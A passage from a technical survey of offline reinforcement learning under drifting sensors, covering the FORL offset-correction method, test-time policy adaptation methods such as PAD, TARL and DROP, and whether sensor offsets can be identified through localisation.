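The rule computes each coordinate of the estimate by subtracting one of Lag-Llama's forecast offsets for that sensor from the reading. The diffusion model affects which forecast is used, but it can't move the estimate outside the range the forecasts allow. A candidate at the far end of the maze therefore does no harm if no forecast puts the robot near it. However, FORL also can't recover a true offset outside the range of the forecasts, even when the robot's movements clearly indicate it.

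### Tests against the forecast alone

Ada and colleagues tested FORL on six D4RL tasks and two OGBench tasks. They took the offsets for successive episodes from successive entries in a time series, using series from five datasets. They ran each combination of task and time-series dataset with five random seeds. All the methods in a comparison used the same trained policy, so differences in score came from the state estimates.

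The five datasets have limited variety because three of them derive from a single collection of electricity-use records. The other two contain half-hourly Australian electricity demand and daily exchange rates. None of the five records the drift of an actual sensor.

The first alternative to FORL subtracts Lag-Llama's mean forecast throughout the episode. The second also passes the result through DMBP to remove the remaining error. The table gives average normalised scores, with DQL as the base policy in D4RL and Flow Q-learning in OGBench.

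| Task | Forecast alone | Forecast and DMBP | FORL | Range of FORL across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D medium | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 | 51.2 to 103.4 |
| Maze2D large | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 | 12.0 to 58.4 |
| AntMaze umaze | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 | 65.3 to 81.3 |
| AntMaze medium | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 | 26.7 to 64.2 |
| AntMaze large | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 11.3 to 46.7 |
| Kitchen | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 | 10.3 to 33.1 |
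| OGBench AntMaze large | 21.2 | – | 42.2 | 15.3 to 75.8 |
| OGBench cube | 5.2 | – | 45.7 | 23.7 to 70.0 |

FORL has the highest average in every task. Across the five D4RL mazes, it averages 54.3, compared with 28.7 for the forecast alone and 29.7 for the forecast with DMBP. DMBP adds only one point, which fits the argument that denoising can't remove a persistent error. A wrong forecast leaves a smaller offset that is still constant throughout the episode.

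The advantage over the forecast alone is smallest in the kitchen, at 3.2 points. Scores there are low for every method, perhaps because the arm starts in unusual positions, which better readings don't change.

The cube task, where 17 readings are shifted, gives the clearest evidence for combining the two sources. The forecast alone succeeds in 5.2% of runs and the diffusion model alone in 5.0%, while FORL, which combines them, succeeds in 45.7%. In the OGBench maze, with offsets at half size, FORL scores twice as high as the forecast alone.

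FORL also depends on forecast quality. In six of the eight tasks, FORL scored lowest with the exchange-rate data. Exchange rates are hard to predict, and Rasul and colleagues had kept them out of Lag-Llama's training data. That training data did include energy data, so the forecaster may have had an advantage on the electricity series that it would not have on an unfamiliar sensor's offsets.

A correction should also not lower performance when the sensors have no offset. With the offsets set to zero, FORL scored about the same as the other methods in the mazes.

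### Better estimates or easier routes

FORL's lower error could in principle come from keeping the robot on its route, since a robot that gets lost ends up in unusual places where its position may be harder to estimate. Ada and colleagues checked this by calculating both methods' estimates along the same route. When the forecast alone guided the robot through the large Maze2D maze, the forecast's estimates were on average 2.37 units from the true state, and FORL's were 1.63 units from it. When FORL guided the robot, the errors were 1.91 units for the forecast and 1.39 for FORL. FORL was also more accurate in the other four mazes, whichever method guided the robot.

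The same measurements show how much a modest gain in accuracy can raise the score. The next table compares each method's error while it guided the robot.

| Maze | Error, forecast alone | Error, FORL | Reduction in error | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D medium | 1.68 | 1.25 | 26% | 36.9 |
| Maze2D large | 2.37 | 1.39 | 41% | 31.7 |
| AntMaze umaze | 3.51 | 2.31 | 34% | 30.2 |
| AntMaze medium | 5.33 | 4.74 | 11% | 6.6 |
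| AntMaze large | 8.07 | 5.89 | 27% | 22.6 |

In the medium Maze2D maze, the error is only a quarter smaller, but the score is twice as high. If the maze has a sharp limit on error, like the one in the one-dimensional example, a small reduction can bring many episodes under it. AntMaze medium has the smallest reduction in error and also the smallest gain in score. The remaining errors are not negligible, which is consistent with FORL still scoring well below what is possible with correct readings in the large mazes.

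### Other ways to combine the two sources

Ada and colleagues compared closest match with four other rules, all using the same diffusion model and the same forecasts. One rule chooses the candidate nearest to the mean forecast, and another chooses the candidate nearest to the median. A third fits a bell curve to the forecasts in each coordinate and chooses the candidate with the highest probability under those curves. These three rules return a complete candidate from the diffusion model, so they cannot mix coordinates from different places.

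The fourth alternative, *density weighting*, returns a weighted average of the forecasts. For each coordinate, it places a small bell curve around every candidate value and adds the curves into a smooth density. A forecast state's weight is the product of the densities at its coordinates, so forecasts close to many candidates count for more. In the first hand-worked example, with the forecast values paired in the order listed, the estimate is about (5.3, 1.9). This is further from the candidate (6, 1) than the closest match is, because all three forecasts contribute.

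The table omits the median-based rule, which performed similarly to the mean-based rule except in Maze2D medium, where it scored 53.3.

| Task | Candidate nearest to mean forecast | Most probable candidate | Density weighting | Closest match (FORL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D medium | 44.6 | 44.5 | 75.4 | 74.1 |
| Maze2D large | 19.8 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 38.8 |
| AntMaze umaze | 67.8 | 67.2 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
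| AntMaze medium | 32.6 | 34.8 | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| AntMaze large | 22.3 | 21.6 | 30.4 | 34.6 |
| OGBench cube | – | 22.3 | 8.2 | 45.7 |

Density weighting averages higher than closest match in three of the five mazes, and by more than eight points in AntMaze medium. Across all five mazes, closest match leads by only 54.3 to 51.5, mostly because of Maze2D large. The main reason to prefer closest match is therefore its consistency. It has no very bad result, while density weighting does worse than every other rule in the table in Maze2D large and falls to 8.2 on the cube.

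Some of density weighting's failures may come from how it sets the width of its bell curves. It uses Scott's rule, which bases the width on the overall spread of the candidates. If 50 candidates split evenly between columns 1 and 7, each curve gets a standard deviation of about 1.4 columns, even if every candidate is exactly on one of the two columns. The density is then too blurred to separate neighbouring corridors. In the cube task, the weight is also a product over many readings, so one poor forecast can bring it close to zero. When all the weights are close to zero, the method falls back on the mean forecast. Its score of 8.2 is consistent with this, as it is close to the 5.2 of the forecast alone. In their conference slides, Ada and colleagues point out that closest match needs neither a width setting nor a fallback.

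The rules that return a complete candidate average 37 to 39 points in the mazes, well below both rules that return a value based on the forecasts. They avoid impossible combinations of coordinates, but if they choose the wrong candidate, the estimate can be at the other end of the maze. Ada and colleagues attribute the failures of the most-probable-candidate rule to biased forecasts, which can make a distant group of candidates look more likely than the correct one. In a closer study of one large-maze task, that rule had an average error of 2.05 units and a maximum of 9.33, compared with 0.87 and 2.40 for closest match.

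The forecast alone had a maximum error of 6.28 in that study. FORL uses the same mean forecast until its window is full, so it should have had a similar error at the start of the same episode. Its reported maximum of 2.40 presumably leaves out those opening steps and measures accuracy only once FORL has enough movements. That accuracy doesn't help a robot that has to turn correctly in its first 128 steps.

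### Changes other than a constant offset

Ada and colleagues state that FORL is limited by its assumption of additive changes, and they leave more general changes to future work. FORL works mainly because subtracting one reading from another removes a constant offset, but subtraction does not remove most other sensor faults. If a position sensor reads 20% too high, a movement of 0.40 columns appears as 0.48, and the diffusion model receives movements that do not fit the actions. A sensor stuck at one value shows no movement, which looks the same as a robot pushing against a wall. Random noise also causes more trouble in differences than in single readings. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which may be larger than the distance the robot moves in one step.

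A preliminary experiment suggests that FORL can tolerate some scaling of the sensor readings. In Maze2D large, Ada and colleagues multiplied both position readings by a common factor and added the usual offsets. The factor changed over time and, by their formula, would mostly have stayed between about 0.8 and 1.3. FORL averaged 34.0, compared with 38.8 when there were only offsets. Under the same scaling and offsets, the forecast alone averaged 7.7 and the uncorrected policy 1.8. This evidence is weaker than that from the main tests because the experiment covered only one maze and did not use the usual five seeds.

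This may be partly because FORL chooses a new offset at every step. With a scale factor of c, the total error at position s is b + (c − 1)s. For c = 1.2, this is b + 0.4 in column 2 and b + 1.4 in column 7. FORL can treat the error as a slightly different offset in each place, as long as the forecasts cover the range and the distorted movements still lead the diffusion model to roughly the right candidates. Both conditions would be harder to meet with a larger scale factor or a different factor for each sensor.

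## Changing the policy during deployment

FORL removes a constant offset by subtraction, which is little help with a frozen sensor or a camera that has been knocked out of position. An engineer who can't predict how a sensor will change may prefer to update the policy during deployment. This doesn't require a model of the fault, and every step provides new training data in the form of a reading, an action and the next reading.

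Small changes to a network's weights can undo many faults exactly. The first layer of a typical network computes Wo + d, where o is the reading, W is a table of weights and d is a list of constants. If the correct reading is s and the sensors add an offset b, replacing d with d − Wb gives W(s + b) + d − Wb = Ws + d, the same result as without the offset. Dividing a sensor's column of W by 1.2 corrects for a sensor that reads 20% too high, and swapping two columns corrects for two swapped connectors. The agent on the line from the earlier example needs only one new constant. With an offset of 1, the policy a = −0.5·o + 0.5 pushes back by half of the true position.

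These weights are hard to find. During training, rewards show which changes help, but a deployed robot usually receives none. It needs a substitute score that it can compute from its own readings and actions. This score has to get worse when the readings are false, or it won't show that anything needs to change.

### Predicting the robot's own action

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, use a prediction task as the substitute. Their method, PAD, is for policies that act on camera images. An *encoder* e turns each image into a list of features, and an action head turns the features into an action. PAD adds another head, g, which receives the features of two successive images and predicts the action the robot took between them. For continuous actions the loss is

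L = ‖aₜ − g(e(oₜ), e(oₜ₊₁))‖².

The robot always has a record of the action it took, so it can calculate this loss anywhere. During training, PAD minimises the ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus a multiple of L. At deployment, only L is available. After each step, PAD makes one small update to e and g that lowers L, and the unchanged action head then uses the updated features. The updates accumulate until the episode ends.

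Predicting the action requires the encoder to produce features that show what the action changed. An encoder trained instead to predict the next features from the current features and the action could solve that task perfectly by giving every image the same features, which would be useless to the policy.

Hansen and colleagues changed the colours of the robot and its surroundings in nine simulated control tasks. The table gives average returns for five of them. "Fixed" and "adapting" both refer to a policy trained with the prediction task, and "varied colours" refers to an ordinary policy trained on 100 colour schemes.

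| Task | Varied colours | Fixed | Adapting | Fixed, episodes 10 times longer | Adapting, episodes 10 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 594 | 406 | 468 | 3,830 | 5,505 |
| Finger, spin | 465 | 757 | 803 | 7,249 | 7,496 |
| Reacher | 105 | 201 | 214 | 1,788 | 2,152 |
| Cheetah, run | 145 | 121 | 159 | 1,117 | 1,208 |
| Cartpole, balance | 867 | 835 | 848 | 7,746 | 7,670 |

Adapting raised the return in all nine tasks and beat training with varied colours in six of them. Several of the gains are smaller than the spread between training runs. The walker's gain grew from 15% in ordinary episodes to 44% in long ones, so the updates evidently kept helping as the episode went on. When Hansen and colleagues discarded each update after one step, most or all of the benefit disappeared in six of the nine tasks.

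Part of PAD's advantage over an ordinary policy comes from how it is trained. In the finger task, where a robot finger has to keep an object turning, an ordinary policy scored 626. Training with the prediction task raised the score to 757, and adapting during deployment added only 46 more.

Hansen and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical Kinova robot arm with an uncalibrated camera. The arm had to reach for a red disc or push a cube onto it. Each success rate comes from 25 runs.

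| Task and surroundings | Ordinary policy | Varied training | PAD, fixed | PAD, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, plain table | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach, patterned cloth | 48% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Reach, disco lights | 72% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Push, plain table | 88% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| Push, patterned cloth | 60% | 64% | 64% | 88% |
| Push, disco lights | 60% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

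On the patterned cloth, adapting the policy led to six more successes out of 25 in each task. The cloth also increased friction, so the pushing result reflects changes in both appearance and dynamics. But PAD also did best under the disco lights, which changed little except the images.

The prediction task has to suit the problem. For a maze game with a few discrete actions, Hansen and colleagues trained the extra head to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Adapting with this task raised the average return in all four altered mazes, for example from −84 to 312 under new lighting, whereas adapting with action prediction lowered it in all four.

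PAD's results show that a policy can recover from changed images without rewards, but they are less informative about numerical sensors. New colours disturb the features and make the robot's actions hard to predict, so the encoder has to extract the robot's movement again to lower the loss. An offset in a sensor's readings may leave the actions just as easy to predict. Suppose the maze robot moves from column 3.0 to 3.4 while its sensor reads 5.0 and then 5.4. In open space, the same push would produce this movement in either place, so g predicts the push correctly from the false readings and the encoder does not change.

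A collision at a place where the log shows an opening would raise the loss. The robot pushed north and its reading didn't change, but in the log, an unchanged reading there would mean that it hadn't pushed. The update could lower the loss in several ways, however. It could make the features of column 5 resemble those of column 3, or of any other column with a wall to the north, or it could alter g so that it associates a lack of movement with a push.

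Hansen and colleagues trained all their policies online, using A2C in the maze game and soft actor-critic elsewhere. An offline log contains everything the action-prediction loss requires, since each transition includes two successive readings and an action. But if the log comes from a consistent controller, g can learn to predict the action from the first reading alone. For example, if the controller always pushed north in column 5, g can learn to predict "north" whenever the first reading is "column 5". A policy trained on the same log will also push north when it reads "column 5", so the prediction will be correct wherever the robot actually is. Exploration during online training makes this shortcut less reliable, because the same reading then leads to different actions. Anyone using PAD offline would therefore want a log with varied actions.

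### Matching features to those from training

Another readily available signal is the difference between features at deployment and features from training. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (2021) uses adversarial training to adjust the encoder until the two sets have similar distributions. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish between the two sets, while the encoder learns to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart from training features. In a common version, the discriminator outputs a probability D that a feature vector came from training, and the encoder's loss is −ln D. The loss falls from 2.3 when D = 0.1, where the discriminator classifies the features as probably from deployment, to 0.69 when D = 0.5, where it rates both sources as equally likely.

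In tests of policies that act on images, the method's advantage over data augmentation grew as the deployment surroundings became less like the training ones.

Matching the distribution of deployment data to that of the training data assumes that the robot visits the same mix of places as it did during training. Suppose the log covers columns 1 to 8 evenly, with an average of 4.5, and the position sensor now has an offset of +2. If the robot visits all the columns evenly, its readings average 6.5, and matching the averages correctly shifts them by −2. If its current task keeps it in columns 5 to 8, its readings average 8.5, and matching shifts them by −4, which is two columns too far. The same procedure would create a two-column error even if the sensor were perfect. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* acknowledges that sampling suitable trajectories is an open problem and proposes that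 later methods gather deployment data that better resembles the training data.

Known pairs of observations avoid this problem. *UniLatent* (2026) transfers policies between robots that look different, using images that show each robot in the same situation. It trains the encoder for the source robot to give each image the same features that a frozen encoder gives to its partner, with the loss

L = ‖e_source(o_source) − e_target(o_target)‖².

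The method then trains the policy on the aligned features. Differences in where the two robots spend their time no longer matter, because every image has a known partner. However, the alignment requires images from the new conditions before deployment. An engineer could produce these for a planned change of camera, but not for an unforeseen change such as a knocked bracket.

*RARA* (2026) shows another way new images can make a policy fail. It examines a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The model's features clearly separated five tasks from its original training data but bunched together for five tasks in an unfamiliar simulator. If different situations have nearly the same features, matching the overall distribution can't distinguish them. RARA moves the new features towards a relevant part of the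 original feature space before training the policy on the new actions. That training needs examples of correct actions, which a robot with a drifting sensor doesn't have.

Vision-language-action models usually learn by imitating demonstrations. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts one without demonstrations by predicting the visual features that follow its actions. It updates a prompt, a small set of extra inputs that depend on the current images and instruction. VANE applies each proposed update to the working policy only after later observations support it, and it can reverse the change. PAD, by contrast, uses each update immediately. Ji and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the task and the robot.

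### Making the policy more confident

Both PAD and latent alignment rely on evidence that the policy's features are wrong. *Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) introduces TARL, which is built specifically for offline-trained policies and instead uses the policy's uncertainty about its action. The reasoning is that uncertainty often indicates an unfamiliar situation, where an offline policy could easily choose an action that the log doesn't support.

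For discrete actions, TARL measures uncertainty by the *entropy* of the action probabilities,

H = −Σ π(a|o)·ln π(a|o),

and adjusts the policy to reduce it. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03. A small step to lower it raises the score of the leading action and lowers the other two. At 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.64. The update therefore makes the policy more committed to the action it already preferred, without checking whether that preference was correct.

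For continuous actions, such as the strength of a push, the policy outputs a normal distribution, and TARL narrows it. The entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is ln(σ√(2πe)), so halving σ lowers the entropy by 0.69 regardless of the average push. Reducing σ alone would not change the behavior of a robot that always carries out the average push. But an update can also change the average, because the average and σ usually come from the same hidden layers.

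TARL updates only the layer-normalisation parameters. A normalisation layer rescales the features x inside the network to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then multiplies each one by a learned number and adds another:

yᵢ = gᵢ·(xᵢ − mean(x)) / sd(x) + hᵢ.

A layer of 256 features has 512 such numbers, compared with 65,792 parameters in an ordinary layer connecting 256 features to 256 others. Updating so few numbers is quick and limits how far the policy can change, and it may still be enough to correct some sensor faults. If a normalisation layer follows the network's first layer, changing h can remove a constant offset, but only approximately, because the offset also affects the mean and standard deviation in the formula.

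TARL also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adapted policy and the original one, to prevent errors from accumulating. For the change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), this divergence is about 0.20. A tight limit would stop the policy well before it changed that much.

Xu and colleagues tested TARL on Atari games and D4RL. They highlight a return 13.6% higher than CQL's on the expert Hopper data. In their summary of the experiments, they mention no test that alters the observation function. TARL's gains are therefore evidence that more decisive actions can help an offline policy in ordinary deployment, where it may reach states that its training data covers poorly, but not that TARL can compensate for a changed sensor.

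TARL gets the wrong signal when a sensor offset produces ordinary readings. Suppose a maze robot is in column 3 but its sensor reads "column 5". The policy may already give a push north a probability of 0.9, because the log contains many such pushes from column 5. Entropy is then already low, and TARL can only lower it further by making the wrong push more likely. If the reading is inside a wall, the policy may be less certain, but TARL then strengthens whichever action happens to have the highest probability.

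*Rethinking Entropy in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a more general analysis, also concludes that lowering entropy alone is not enough. It recommends also lowering *energy*, which is used as a measure of how unusual the input is. Energy is usually −ln Σ exp(vₐ), where the vₐ are the scores that a network turns into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10, and so the same entropy, but their energies differ by 10. A policy can therefore be equally confident about a familiar input and an unusual one. Energy could help with a position inside a wall, but probably not with a false reading of "column 5", which looks familiar.

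### Using value estimates from training

An offline policy often comes with Q-values, which estimate how good an action is and so seem a better guide than confidence. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that a major obstacle for offline methods is the policy's behaviour in unfamiliar states at test time, rather than its behaviour in states like those in the data. It proposed two ways to improve the policy during deployment. One of them, test-time training, updates the policy on the observations it meets with the loss

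L = −Q(o, π(o)) + β·KL(π‖π_base),

where β sets how strongly the policy is held to the base policy.

Alfarra and colleagues compared several values of β on a simulated four-legged robot with a 4 kg weight on one calf. The return fell steadily from 16.8 at β = 0 to 15.6 at β = 0.08. Their method, TEMPO, therefore omits the term that β weights. It favours actions for which the critic, the network that estimates Q, predicts a wide range of outcomes, because very precise predictions can be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. It also stores observations with low estimated values and updates the policy on a sample of them every 128 steps.

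Across eight combinations of extra weight and difficult ground, the average reward was 11.2 without adaptation, 12.5 with plain value maximisation and 14.1 with TEMPO. These tests changed the robot's dynamics, not its sensors, and the policies learned online. With a weight on its leg, the robot still measures its posture correctly, so the critic can still detect a bad posture. It would lose this ability if the posture readings were wrong.

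Whether to hold the policy near its starting point depends on how reliable the signal is. *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for continuing to train an offline policy with real rewards, uses a similar divergence term but reduces its weight steadily to zero:

βₜ = β₀·max(1 − t/T, 0).

With T = 10,000, the weight is half its original size after 5,000 steps. By then the rewards have begun to show which departures from the base policy are worthwhile. TARL receives no rewards, so it has no comparable evidence that relaxing its limit is safe.

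### Choosing a behaviour for each state

*Design from Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents DROP, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adapts z, a short list of numbers that selects the policy's behaviour. Before training, DROP sorts the recorded runs by return and divides them into groups. In a maze log, one group might contain slow runs that keep to wide corridors, and another might contain fast runs that cut corners. DROP learns a z for each group and trains one policy, β(o, z), to imitate the group that z represents. Values of z between those learned for the groups give intermediate behaviours.

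DROP also learns a score f(o, a, z), which estimates the return from taking action a and then continuing with behaviour z. Ordinary offline methods improve the policy and its value estimates in turn, so an error in one can enlarge the error in the other. DROP avoids this loop by evaluating only the recorded behaviours during training. It leaves the search for a better one until deployment, when it solves

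z* = arg max_z f(o, β(o, z), z)

at each step by gradient ascent. A robot can then use the careful behaviour in a narrow passage and the fast one in an open room. Without a safeguard, the search could find a strange z with a falsely high score, so training lowers the scores of values of z unlike those of the groups.

Liu and colleagues report that DROP has an average probability of improvement above 80% over earlier methods that also avoid the loop. This statistic measures how often a run of DROP beats a run of an earlier method, not the size of the gain. DROP also did as well as or better than the standard offline methods in their comparison.

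### Planning with a learned model

In *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026) change the policy's weights before every action. They build on model predictive control, a long-established engineering method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. They train a policy and its critic on the log, along with a diffusion model that generates the next state from the current state and action, and a separate network that predicts the reward.

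At each step, the method begins with the current reading and imagines M possible futures, each H steps long. It scores a future as

r(s̃₀, ã₀) + γ·r(s̃₁, ã₁) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(s̃_{H−1}, ã_{H−1}) + γ^H·Q(s̃_H, ã_H),

where s̃ and ã are imagined states and actions, and s̃₀ is the current reading. The random numbers in the diffusion model stay fixed during this calculation, so the method can trace how each weight in the policy affects every imagined state and the final score. It changes the weights to raise the average score, and the robot carries out the first action of the updated policy.

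Deb and colleagues argue that the next state and reward are easier to learn than a Q-value, which has to summarise the whole future. Their method still relies on a Q-value at the end of each imagined run. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, for instance, this Q-value has a weight of about 0.90, so in a maze with a distant goal it would supply nearly the whole score. Even so, the imagined steps let the policy compare the places its actions lead to.

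They report consistent gains over strong offline methods on 24 D4RL datasets, 18 with walking and running robots and six with AntMaze. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because each real step requires generating many imagined steps and backpropagating through all of them. A generator that produces the next state in one pass, instead of by gradual denoising, kept much of the gain with a fraction of the computation.

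Neither DROP nor Deb and colleagues' planner protects against a false reading. DROP chooses the z with the highest score for o, and the planner simulates futures that start from o. If o = s + b, both optimise for a robot at s + b. When the robot in column 3 reads "column 5", the simulated robot drives north through an opening and earns a good score, so the planner keeps a plan that drives the real robot into the wall.

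Better planning can even make the outcome slightly worse. Suppose the agent on the line starts at 3 with an offset of 1, and its penalty at each step is its distance from 0. As before, the original policy takes it through the goal and then gradually to −1. A planner with a perfect model starts from the reading of 4 and pushes by −4, which takes the agent straight to −1, where it stays because the reading is 0. Its total penalty is slightly higher because it reaches −1 sooner and never passes through the goal.

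The planner produces evidence of the fault. It predicted that the maze robot's next reading would be one row further north, but the reading stayed the same. The method doesn't use this difference when it generates its next set of futures from the new reading. A designer could store such differences and use them to estimate the offset, which would turn the method into a form of observation correction.

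### Feedback from the task

A measure of progress that doesn't depend on the faulty sensor would avoid this problem. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates a vision-language-action model during operation, using a frequent reward for progress on the task. If a robot's joint sensor drifts, such a reward could be computed from a separate camera's images. But if the camera has changed, a reward based on its images may also be wrong.

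*Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also uses feedback but leaves the large model unchanged. Its method, PDF, addresses models that have memorised demonstrations and fail when an object is in a slightly different position. When the model is uncertain, PDF gives it several altered copies of the image and chooses the action by vote. A small added module also learns from later feedback to adjust the scores of the possible actions, which can correct confident mistakes that TARL would strengthen.

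PDF raised the success rate by 7.4% on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and the score on Atari games by 10.3 points on a scale based on human performance. The robot results come from policies trained by imitation, which have no Q-values from offline reinforcement learning. Voting probably helps less when a camera has moved, because every altered copy is made from the same displaced image and many of the votes may share its error. The delayed feedback is more promising in that case because it depends on what happened after the action.

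### Training offline for later learning

All these methods start from a policy trained to work without further learning, and at most they add a prediction task to that training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that when policies will continue to improve after deployment, offline training should instead produce a good starting point for learning, even if that makes the policy somewhat less cautious. Such a policy needs to remember what has happened, try uncertain actions, and change course when they fail.

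In the paper's Bayesian version, the policy considers several possible environments M that all fit the log D. After a history h of readings and actions, their probabilities become

P(M | D, h) ∝ P(M | D) × P(h | M).

Suppose the maze robot assigns an 80% probability to its position sensor being correct and 20% to it having an offset of +2. The sensor reads "column 5", and the robot pushes north but doesn't move. This would happen 5% of the time in column 5, perhaps because the wheels slipped, and every time in column 3. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for a correct sensor and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for an offset, so the probability of an offset rises to 0.20 / 0.24, or about 83%. The robot can now act as if it were in column 3 without changing its weights.

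The possibilities must include the offset from the start. The paper is mainly about gaps in the log, such as corridors that no recorded robot entered, and about tasks or dynamics that change later. A log from accurate sensors leaves those corridors uncertain but gives no reason to doubt the sensors. The designer would therefore have to add offsets by hand, which again means modelling the fault in advance.

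A policy of this kind may also choose an action for the information it provides. Suppose the robot has two equally likely positions, and acting for the wrong one means never reaching the goal. Acting at once yields half of the possible return on average. If the robot can determine its position in three extra steps, then with γ = 0.99 it keeps 0.99³ ≈ 97% of the return, so testing first is much better. If it is already 99% sure of its position, acting at once yields 99% on average, which is better than testing.

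The drawback of this approach is that the policy must interact with the environment. Learning from memory, planning and temporarily updating the weights need little new data, while full online training needs much more. Collecting even a little data can be dangerous, because an uncertain action may damage a robot or harm a patient. Making the policy less cautious also brings back overestimated values, such as the 0.95 for driving into a wall in the earlier maze example. The policy would try that move and learn from the collision that the value was too high.

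The paper argues that a policy can stay somewhat cautious and still revise its decisions. It also argues that leaving all adaptation to later training is wasteful, because a policy that gives useful actions almost no probability will be slow to rediscover them. Part of its evidence comes from small bandit-like problems, in which adaptive policies beat fixed ones. The paper acknowledges that the probabilities usually cannot be calculated exactly and that few offline benchmarks measure whether a policy improves during deployment.

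One proposal is to add up the return over several episodes in the same environment, so that a policy gets credit for early exploration that raises later returns. Suppose a fixed policy scores 60 in every episode, while an adaptive one scores 30, 60, 80 and then 90. The adaptive policy trails 170 to 180 after three episodes but leads 260 to 240 after four. If the sensor gets a new offset every morning and the robot runs one episode a day, the adaptive policy may have to start again each day and score 30, unless it has learned to find the offset within the episode.

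## Whether the true state can be recovered without labels

A robot has no labels, which here would be the true states or offsets, so it can find its new offset within an episode only if its readings and actions contain enough information to determine it. Methods that correct the observation rely on at least some of that information being there, but any single reading fits infinitely many pairs of state and offset. Ada and colleagues call this problem partial identifiability. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would leave only one possible value for it.

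### An open plane and a corridor

Suppose the robot is on an endless flat floor where a push has the same effect everywhere, so that s′ = s + a. Its sensor has an offset b and reads o = s + b. A second robot two columns further east, at s + 2, with an offset of b − 2, also reads s + b. If both robots run the same policy, they choose the same push and then both read s + b + a. The same happens at every later step, so their records stay identical. A policy that explores more doesn't help, because it would also choose the same pushes for both robots. Whatever the robot does, every possible offset stays as likely as it was at the start.

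In a corridor, by contrast, the robot can find the offset by moving until it reaches a wall. Suppose the corridor has eight columns with a wall at each end, and the robot reads "column 5". It could be in any of the eight columns, so the offset (the reading minus the true column) is between −3 and +4. The robot then tries to move east one column at a time. Each successful move rules out one more starting column, and a failed move shows that the robot is in column 8. If it moves once and the next attempt fails, the reading is 6 and the true column is 8, so the offset is −2. The robot never needs more than seven attempts to find the offset.

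Repeated wall patterns make this slower. Suppose a corridor of twelve columns has openings to the north in columns 2, 6 and 10. A robot that reads "column 7" and finds an opening has an offset of +5, +1 or −3. If it goes four columns east and finds another opening, it can't have started in column 10, but columns 2 and 6 both remain possible until it reaches an end wall. A forecast could identify the right column sooner if its error is less than two columns, because the candidates are four columns apart.

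In a bounded, connected maze, a thorough enough search can always identify a constant offset in the position readings. If two starting places gave the same movements for every sequence of pushes, the whole maze would coincide with itself after a shift from one place to the other. That is impossible in a bounded maze, because the shift would move the maze's furthest point in that direction outside the maze. The argument assumes exact movements and a known layout. It also requires a search, but a policy heads for its goal and may reach it or get lost before it meets a wall that distinguishes the possible offsets.

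Sometimes a sensor error can be estimated only after the robot makes the right movement. *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) gives the example of a gyroscope that lies flat and has a constant error about its vertical axis. While the device lies still, the other motion readings contain no information about this error. The estimate of the error began to converge only after 100 samples, when the device started to rotate about another axis.

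### Robots that find their place by touch

Finding a robot's position on a known map is called *localisation*. O'Kane and LaValle (2005), in *Almost-Sensorless Localization*, proved that a compass and a contact sensor are enough for this in any polygonal space without free-standing obstacles. The robot follows a computed sequence of directions and goes as far as it can in each. Localisation becomes impossible if the compass is replaced by an angular odometer, which measures how far the robot has turned and so gives its heading plus an unknown constant offset. In a square room, for instance, a robot with this offset can't tell one corner from another.

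In *Space-Efficient Filters for Mobile Robot Localization from Discrete Limit Cycles*, Alam, Bobadilla and Shell (2018) studied a robot with only a map, a contact sensor and a clock. The robot drives straight until it hits a wall, turns by a fixed angle and drives on, eventually settling into a repeating cycle of bounces. The times between bumps determine its position only up to the symmetries of the space. Alam and colleagues demonstrated this localization method in simulation and on physical robots.

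These results don't show how long localisation takes in an ordinary building. Peng and Weikersdorfer (2019), in *Map as The Hidden Sensor*, simulated a robot that had a map and noisy measurements of its own movement but didn't know its starting position or heading. Their method keeps a probability for every position and heading on the map. It shifts these probabilities with each movement and sets them to zero wherever the robot would be inside an obstacle. Across five floor plans, the average position error was between 11 and 24 metres in the first minute and below 1 metre after five minutes. The robot typically had to travel about 100 metres to find its location. Peng and Weikersdorfer expect large open spaces to be a "tremendous challenge", as the example of the plane suggests.

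### Formal limits

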